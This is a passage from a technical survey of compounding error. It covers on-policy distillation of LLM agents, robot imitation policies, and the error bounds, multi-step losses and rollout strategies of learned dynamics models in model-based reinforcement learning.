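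A rising curve here is weaker evidence of compounding than a positive λ is in a robot. The history contains every earlier turn, so two attempts that open different files at turn 5 still differ at turn 50, even if they do the same things in between. Differences in wording add to the measured drift, as mistakes do.

The team also tested whether it helps to train from states the student itself reached. The student started work on each bug, the expert took over at a random turn, and the student then trained only on the expert's part. The 32-billion-parameter student solved 31.2 percent of a 500-problem test before this further training. It solved 36.0 percent after training on 3,000 more expert recordings, and 39.0 percent after training on 961 recordings and 961 corrected attempts. The larger gain from fewer examples suggests that drift had been causing some of the failures. Corrections that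 began later in the attempt seemed to help slightly more, but the gap between the earliest and latest groups was only eight problems.

*Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) compares training examples that continue from a student's history with ones that continue from a teacher's. Between 82.7 and 85.0 percent of the student histories contained an uncorrected error, compared with 14.0 to 19.1 percent of the teacher histories.

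Two studies of on-policy distillation disagree on whether the drift is gradual. In *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured the teacher's *perplexity*, the exponential of its average log loss on the student's words. High perplexity means the teacher was unlikely to write that text. Perplexity rose from turn to turn and fell only slightly between training steps 100 and 200. The team infers that the teacher's advice is least reliable late in an attempt, whereas the noisy-expert theory assumes that the expert makes mistakes equally often in every state.

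Gui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop, Where to Restart*, found almost no trend in the teacher's approval over the first 13 turns of simulated customer-service tasks. They then aligned 267 failed attempts at the student's first wrong action. Approval was level before that action, dropped by only about 0.3 standard deviations when the student took it, and stayed lower afterward.

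The studies used different tasks, and in Gui and colleagues' setup the prompt leaves out the student's earlier reasoning, so the teacher's input contains little of the student's text. Averaging may also explain some of the disagreement. If each attempt changes abruptly at its own first mistake, the average over many attempts can look like a smooth decline. An abrupt change would fit the proof of the H²ε theorem, in which a policy matches the expert until its first mistake. The change need not be permanent, since *SOD* (2026) describes students that partly return to the teacher's usual behaviour in later steps.

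### Robustness that disappears in rollouts

Drift can also make a safeguard fail even though it works on recorded data. In *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, Malili (2026) studied policies that receive noisy readings of an object's position, training 24 diffusion policies and plain networks on two Robomimic tasks with random errors added to the recorded position. The errors had a standard deviation of 6, 12 or 24 millimetres. The demonstrators' actions stayed the same, so unlike noise injection, this adds no examples of recovery to the data.

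On recorded states, the policies learned to rely less on the reading of the object's position. For a diffusion policy trained with 12-millimetre noise on the task Can, an error in the reading shifted the policy's estimate of that position by only about a quarter as much. The policy could rely less on the reading because the demonstrators steered toward the object's true position, so the position of the robot's hand also indicated where the object was.

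In a rollout, the policy steers the hand, so the hand's position reflects the policy's estimate. Malili shifted the reading by 10 millimetres for a whole episode and measured where the gripper closed. All 24 policies followed the shift more than their responses on recorded states suggested. Of the 15 that passed checks set in advance, eight followed at least 80 percent of the shift, and the other seven followed part of it.

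This goes beyond covariate shift in the strict sense, because the rule linking inputs to outputs changes too. The same hand position and reading call for different actions depending on who has been steering.

The diffusion policies also succeeded less often as training noise increased. With perfect readings on Can, the policy trained without noise succeeded every time, while those trained with 6, 12 and 24 millimetres of noise succeeded 88, 65 and 22 percent of the time. Malili then used policies' responses on recorded states to predict their success at two new noise levels. The predictions were 76.0 and 40.2 percent, and the policies succeeded in 75.8 and 37.5 percent of rollouts. The amount of training noise predicted success just as well, so the experiment doesn't show that the policies failed because they discounted the reading. It used synthetic noise in simulation and two training runs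 per setting.

### Long runs on real robots

Reports from physical robots usually count failures instead of measuring drift. In *Foresight* (2026), the same kind of cloned policy succeeded 8 to 50 percent of the time on three tasks of about 1,150 steps each. It did worst on the task that needed the most precision, so length alone does not determine success. The slide deck *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026) compares four open-source models on one robot and reports about four minutes between human assists. The best model moved objects at 5 percent of human speed. Glitchwire's *Figure's F03 Humanoids Run 24 Hours Without a Failure* (2026) quotes the chief executive of the robot maker Figure as saying that three robots had sorted packages for more than a day without a failure. That result is relevant here only if Figure trained its network by behavioral cloning.

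In *Habilis-β* (2026), Tommoro Robotics reports hour-long runs in which a humanoid robot packed items into boxes on a moving conveyor. The company compared its model with two public ones, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. It trained the public models either on separate episodes, each starting from a prepared position, or on a mixture of free play and continuous recordings in which one cycle runs into the next.

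| Model | Training data | Completed cycles per hour | Success rate | Seconds between interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Separate episodes | 19 | 19.6% | 46 |
| π0.5 | Play and continuous cycles | 79 | 67.5% | 95 |
| GR00T N1.5 | Separate episodes | 33 | 33.0% | 54 |
| GR00T N1.5 | Play and continuous cycles | 63 | 57.7% | 78 |
| Habilis-β | Play and continuous cycles, sped up | 124 | 82.7% | 137 |

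Tommoro Robotics attributes the poor results of the first kind of training to small errors that build up from cycle to cycle, because the robot starts each new cycle wherever the last one left it. The figures are only weak evidence for this, because every failed cycle counts as an intervention, even one that runs out of time, so the last column can be calculated from the two before it. For π0.5 trained on separate episodes, 19 successes at 19.6 percent means about 97 attempts and 78 failures, or one failure every 46 seconds.

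An operator also resets the robot after each failure. That version of π0.5 failed four times in five, so most of its cycles began right after a reset, and errors in the robot's position had little chance to carry over. The objects in the supply bins, however, could stay where earlier attempts had left them. The better results from continuous recordings could come from practice at moving from one cycle to the next, but the play recordings also added other kinds of experience.

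## Compounding error in learned models of the environment

A dynamics model predicts what the environment will do next. Engineers train it much as they train a cloned policy, by supervised learning on recordings. CCIL uses such a model to generate corrections for a cloned policy. More often, a planner or a learning algorithm tries out actions inside the model, which is cheaper and safer than trying them on a robot. To predict many steps ahead, the model takes each prediction as the input for the next, so small errors can compound. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists this compounding among the field's open challenges.

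### The environment as the expert

Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, treat the dynamics model as a second imitator, with the environment as its expert. Given a state and an action, the model predicts the next state. Standard training minimises one-step prediction error on recorded states, but in a rollout only the first input state is recorded, and the model predicts the rest.

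*Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) points out that some of the predicted states a model takes as input could never occur in the real environment. A model of a car might predict that the wheels are slightly below the road surface, and no recording shows what happens next. A long prediction is therefore wrong both because the model is imperfect on real states and because nearly all of its inputs are inaccurate.

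### How fast one-step errors grow

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, bound the error after n steps. They assume that a single prediction is never more than Δ from the true next state, for any state and action. They also assume that the model's predictions from two states a distance d apart, under the same action, are at most K·d apart, where K is called the *Lipschitz constant*.

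Let δ_n be the distance between the predicted and the real state after n steps. To bound it, imagine giving the model the real state at step n − 1 instead of its own prediction. The output would be within Δ of the truth. It would also be within K·δ_{n−1} of what the model actually predicts, because the two inputs are δ_{n−1} apart. Adding the two distances gives

δ_n ≤ K·δ_{n−1} + Δ,

and since the rollout starts from a real state,

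δ_n ≤ Δ·(1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1)).

For a one-step error of 0.01, the bound is:

| K | 5 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.06 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

K works like *a* in the toy car. After five steps the three cases are hard to tell apart, but after 50 the error is over 100 times larger with K = 1.1 than with K = 0.9. The bound is exact when the model is deterministic and linear.

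The argument also works with K measured on the environment instead of the model, so the smaller of the two constants applies. However, an environment that settles by itself doesn't guarantee accurate predictions from a badly behaved model, because the bound requires Δ to hold in every state. If the environment shrinks a deviation to 0.9 of its size and the model enlarges it to 1.1, the two disagree by 0.2 for a deviation of 1, so Δ can't be 0.01 there. Held-out recordings measure the error only in states like the recorded ones, so covariate shift can invalidate the bound by taking the rollout to states where the one-step error is much larger than measured.

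For random environments, Asadi and colleagues measure error by the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. If the environment moves a car 2 centimetres left or right at random and the model predicts 2.1 centimetres, the Wasserstein distance is 0.1 centimetres. The total variation distance would be at its maximum, because the two distributions have no outcomes in common. Hellinger distance has the same problem for cloned policies with continuous actions.

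The error in predicted states leads to an error in predicted reward. If K_R limits how steeply the reward changes with the state, the predicted and real discounted totals differ by at most

γ·K_R·Δ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γK)).

With γ = 0.99, K_R = 1 and Δ = 0.01, the bound is about 9 for K = 0.9 and 99 for K = 1. At K = 1 it grows with the square of the effective horizon, like the H²ε bound for cloning. At K = 1.1 the sum behind the formula doesn't converge, so the bound is not finite.

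Bounds of this kind can be far too pessimistic. Song and Cai (*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, 2026) study models of networks, such as a set of software tools that call one another. They use the pattern of links and the sizes of the model's weights to estimate how much an error can grow per step. Across seven kinds of 50-node network, the estimates ranged from 8.7 to 225, yet the typical measured error hardly changed between steps 4 and 32. The fully connected network had the highest estimate and the lowest error after 32 steps. Some rollouts diverged, most often on networks with a few highly connected hubs, where the estimate was only 24.

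### Short rollouts from real states

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, ask when a policy that improves inside a learned model also improves in reality. Let ε_m be the model's error on states visited by the policy that collected the data, and let ε_π be the largest difference between that policy and the new one. They measure both by total variation distance. If rewards are at most r_max in size, then

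real return ≥ return in the model − 2γ·r_max(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² − 4r_max·ε_π/(1 − γ).

A policy whose reward in the model rises by more than the subtracted amount is guaranteed to improve in the real environment. With γ = 0.99, r_max = 1 and ε_m = 0.001, that amount is 19.8 if the policy hasn't changed, and 59.8 if it has changed by 0.001. Since total discounted reward can't exceed 100, few improvements would be large enough for the guarantee to apply.

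This bound assumes that the model simulates whole episodes. Janner and colleagues instead start from states in the recordings and run the current policy inside the model for only k steps. This separates the length of the model's rollouts from the length of the task. If ε_m′ is the model's error on states that the *current* policy visits, the gap between real and predicted return is, after some algebra, at most

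2r_max·[γ^k·ε_π/(1 − γ)² + k·ε_m′/(1 − γ)].

Longer rollouts shrink the ε_π term, because the training data then reflects more of what the current policy does, but each step adds model error. An extra step helps as long as γ^k is above ε_m′/ε_π. For γ = 0.99, the best k is 23 if ε_m′ is 80 percent of ε_π and 69 if it is half. If ε_m′ is as large as ε_π, the model brings no benefit.

Estimating ε_m′ pessimistically, as ε_m + 2ε_π, always makes the best k zero, so Janner and colleagues measured ε_m′ instead. They trained a model on one policy's data, kept improving the policy without retraining the model, and tracked the model's error. The error rose as the policy changed, but more slowly when the model was trained on more data.

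The MBPO algorithm repeatedly collects real data, retrains its model, generates many short rollouts from the model and trains the policy on them. On Ant, a simulated four-legged body, it performed as well after 300,000 real steps as the same learning method did after 3 million steps without a model. On Hopper, a one-legged body, the best schedule raised the rollout length from 1 to 15 steps during training, but keeping it at 1 retained much of the benefit. The model could predict 200 steps fairly accurately, yet rollouts of that length trained worse policies than short ones. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

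### Training a model on its own predictions

Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015), in *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models*, adapt DAgger to prediction in a method called Data as Demonstrator. The method runs the model along a recorded trajectory, feeding it its own predictions. It pairs each predicted state with the state that came next in the recording, adds these pairs to the training data and retrains, so the model learns to return to the recorded trajectory after an error. They proved a guarantee that links training error to multi-step error, and their method improved predictions of physical systems and video textures. Talvitie had proposed a similar method, hallucinated replay, in 2014.

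The new labels differ from DAgger's because nobody has observed what the environment does from the predicted state. Suppose the recorded car drives straight along the lane centre and the model wrongly places it one centimetre to the left. The model then learns from the new pair that a car one centimetre to the left returns to the centre by itself, although a real car would stay off-centre. Training on such pairs helps the model follow recorded trajectories, but a planner that relied on the model could fail to correct real offsets.

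The original method dealt with systems that had no control inputs. In *Improved Learning of Dynamics for Control*, Venkatraman, Capobianco and colleagues (2016) extended it to systems with actions and used the resulting models to design controllers for simulated and physical robots.

### Predicting several steps at once

A model can also avoid using its own predictions as inputs. Asadi and colleagues' 2019 model consists of H separate functions. The function for step h takes the real starting state and the first h actions, and predicts the resulting state. Intermediate predictions serve only to choose the next action. Like a chunked policy, the model works from one real observation for several steps.

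Asadi and colleagues bound the error in the predicted total reward over H steps for one-step and multi-step models. In the one-step bound, an error at step h counts H − h times because it affects every later state. In the multi-step bound, the error at each step counts once. If every prediction were wrong by the same amount e, and the reward changed by at most one unit per unit of distance between states, the bounds for 50 steps would be 1,225e for the one-step model and 49e for the multi-step model.

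But predicting 50 steps ahead is usually harder than predicting one. The analysis accounts for the greater variety of long action sequences, which brings back a term that grows with the square of H but shrinks with more data. It also assumes the training error is the same at every length, which may not be true of a real network. On three small control tasks, with predictions up to eight steps ahead, policies trained with the multi-step model always did at least as well as those trained with a one-step model, and training took less than twice as long.

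Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics*, keep the one-step model and change the loss. During training they run the model for h steps and minimise a weighted sum of its squared errors:

α₁·(error after 1 step)² + … + α_h·(error after h steps)².

Data as Demonstrator treats predicted states as fixed inputs, whereas this loss backpropagates through the whole chain of predictions. Errors tend to grow with each step, so with equal weights the last few terms would dominate the loss. With h = 10, the best weights roughly halved from one step to the next, so the tenth step counted about 1/500 as much as the first.

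The loss helps most when the recordings are noisy. Suppose a state of 1 shrinks to 0.9 and then to 0.81, and the model has to estimate the factor 0.9. A measurement error of 0.1 in the second state gives an estimate of 1.0. The same error in the third state gives √0.91, or about 0.95, which is about half as far off. The advantage reverses for factors below 0.5.

Benechehab and colleagues tested the loss on eight sets of recordings from three simulated systems, with noise of up to 5 percent of each variable's range. With noise, it clearly improved predictions over the next 50 steps on most of the sets. Better predictions did not reliably improve control. On a pole swing-up task without noise, models trained on two or four steps earned slightly more reward than the one-step model. With noise, every model did much worse, and only a version tuned directly for reward slightly outperformed the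 one-step model.

### Comparing whole rollouts

Xu and colleagues change the model's training objective. They train a second network, the *discriminator*, to distinguish recorded transitions from those that occur when the model runs by itself, and they train the model to produce transitions that the discriminator can't tell from recorded ones. This is generative adversarial imitation learning, which others had developed for policies, applied with the environment as the expert. The new objective penalizes the model for any error that leads its rollouts into unrealistic states.

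In their bounds, the part of the value error due to the model is

√2·R_max·√ε / (1 − γ)² for one-step training, and 2√2·R_max·√ε / (1 − γ) for matching rollouts.

For γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.0001, the model-error term in the bound is 141 for one-step training and 2.8 for matching. But ε is the error on recorded states for one-step training and the difference between whole distributions of transitions for matching, and the latter is harder to make small. Swamy and colleagues' comparison of methods for cloning has the same limitation. Both bounds also contain a term for how far the evaluated policy is from the one that collected the data, and this term grows with the square of the effective horizon even for matching.

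In the experiment, each method learned a model from 20 recorded trajectories in each of three simulated environments. Xu and colleagues then compared the value of the data-collecting policy inside the model with its real value. The error was smaller with rollout matching in all three environments. This test leaves out the second term, because the evaluated policy also produced the data.

### Which systems are hard to predict

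Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, varied the system, the data and the network separately. Their main test system was linear, with three state variables and a single number, the *pole*, that sets how quickly deviations die out. The system is stable when the pole's magnitude is below 1.

The pole had the strongest effect on prediction error. As it approached 1, predictions quickly got worse, and above 1 the errors grew too fast to plot. In stable systems, the error settled at a constant level after a short time. Other factors mattered less:

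- More random noise in the system raised the level of the error but did not make it grow faster.
- Increasing the number of state variables from 3 to 81 had little effect on growth, provided the strength of the links between variables stayed the same.
- Changes to the network's depth, width and training set had little effect on the linear system. On simulated robots, the type of model did matter, but no type was best on every robot.

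The design of the linear test probably exaggerates the role of the pole. In each trajectory, both the actions and their effects on the state were random, so no model could learn what an action would do. These unpredictable effects accumulated or died out depending on the pole, however good the network was. When the team removed these effects, errors fell about a hundredfold. Lambert and colleagues note that when errors level off, in most cases they do so only after the predictions have become useless for control.

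Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *SmallWorlds*, compare four types of network on tasks where the state is fully visible and each simulated task isolates one kind of motion. Each network saw 10 real steps and then predicted 90 more from the actions alone. The table gives the mean squared error on four of the tasks:

| Network | Spinning body | Circular motion | Stacking with a robot arm | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
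| Recurrent | 342 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 1,095 |
| Transformer | 64 | 0.98 | 0.085 | 546 |
| Neural ODE | 0.63 | 0.0012 | 0.095 | 2,684 |
| Diffusion | 2.3 | 0.018 | 0.23 | 333 |

A *neural ODE* predicts how fast the state is changing, which suits smooth physical motion but not the abrupt changes of a video game. It was by far the most accurate model on the two motion tasks and by far the least accurate on Pong.

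The team also extended the predictions on three tasks. The neural ODE's error started low and then grew exponentially, which they attribute to the model using only the latest predicted state. The other networks' errors rose less, but perhaps only because they gradually lose information about the starting state and predict typical behavior instead. The growth rate alone is therefore a poor measure of a model, since a network that always predicted the average state would show no compounding.

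### Rollouts of several hundred steps

MBPO's results encouraged the use of short rollouts. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) uses long ones instead. Its algorithm, NEUBAY, learns from a fixed set of recordings with rewards and can't collect more data. Like many such methods, it estimates the value of an action by adding up predicted rewards for some number of steps, then adding a learned estimate of the rewards after that. Without new data to correct it, this learned estimate tends to be too high for unfamiliar actions. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the estimate carries 95 percent of its full weight after 5 steps but only 8 percent after 256. Long rollouts therefore reduce the error from this estimate but give the model's own errors more time to grow.

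NEUBAY limits the model's errors in three ways. It trains 100 models and uses a different one for each rollout, so the policy has to work with all of them. It ends a rollout when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the recordings. It also uses *layer normalization*, which rescales a network's internal signals to a fixed size. This limits how far the predicted state can move in each step, so after H steps it can be at most H times that distance from its starting point. The limit rules out exponential growth but doesn't make the predictions accurate. In a test on the simulated cheetah, predicted states without layer normalization grew out of control after about ten steps.

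On most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of the rollouts lasted longer than some figure between 64 and 512 steps. The table gives average scores over 12 sets of walking and running data, on a scale where an expert scores about 100:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 80.1 |
| 20 models instead of 100 | 71.6 |
| 5 models | 65.9 |
| Rollouts end at the 99th percentile of disagreement | 45.1 |
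| Rollouts end at the 90th percentile | 22.5 |

Ending rollouts earlier hurt performance the most, which Ni and colleagues traced to overestimated values. The best competing method scored 83.6. In mazes that a four-legged robot has to cross, NEUBAY averaged 28.8 and the best competing model-based method 64.9. The team attributes this partly to the difficulty of modeling contact with the ground and walls. They also tuned two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment, which is common in this field but impossible for an engineer who has only recordings.

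These results are consistent with those of Janner and colleagues, who could collect new data and used a fixed rollout length. NEUBAY's rollouts are long only where the models' predictions agree. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) also uses uncertainty to set rollout length, and proves an improvement guarantee for the states where the model is reliable.

### Fresh observations and planners that exploit errors

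A new observation corrects the errors that have built up in a dynamics model's predictions, but it doesn't undo a cloned policy's mistakes, which have already moved the real car. In *model predictive control*, a robot plans some steps ahead in the model, carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again. With K = 1.1 and a one-step error of 0.01, a prediction 25 steps ahead is off by at most about 1, however long the task lasts, while a prediction 50 steps ahead without a new observation can be off by up to 11.6. MBPO gets a similar benefit by starting its rollouts from recorded states. Even with fresh observations, a planner that looks only a few steps ahead can miss later consequences.

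Dynamics models are also harder to use because a planner looks for the actions with the highest predicted reward, and these are often the ones that the model overrates. Nothing in cloning similarly searches for states where the policy errs. Suppose 100 plans are all worth zero, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The plan that looks best has an expected estimate of about 2.5. With 1,000 plans it is about 3.2, so a more thorough search widens the gap between predicted and actual reward.

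A policy can exploit errors in a learned model, which researchers call *model exploitation*. Janner and colleagues tested for it on Hopper by comparing a trained policy's returns in the model and in the real simulator. The two agreed closely, and on other tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. Janner and colleagues attribute this to using short rollouts, which give a policy little opportunity to exploit the model's errors.

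A common defence against model error is to subtract a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the models in an ensemble disagree. The penalty also discourages good actions that are missing from the recordings. Ni and colleagues show this with two slot machines, only one of which the recordings cover. A policy trained with a large enough penalty always plays the familiar machine, even when the other pays more, while a policy trained without it tries both, then settles on the better one. Adding the penalty to NEUBAY raised its score on one set of Hopper recordings from 54.2 to 105.8. But across the 12 walking and running datasets, the best penalty raised the average only from 80.1 to 80.4, and the strongest lowered it to 57.4.
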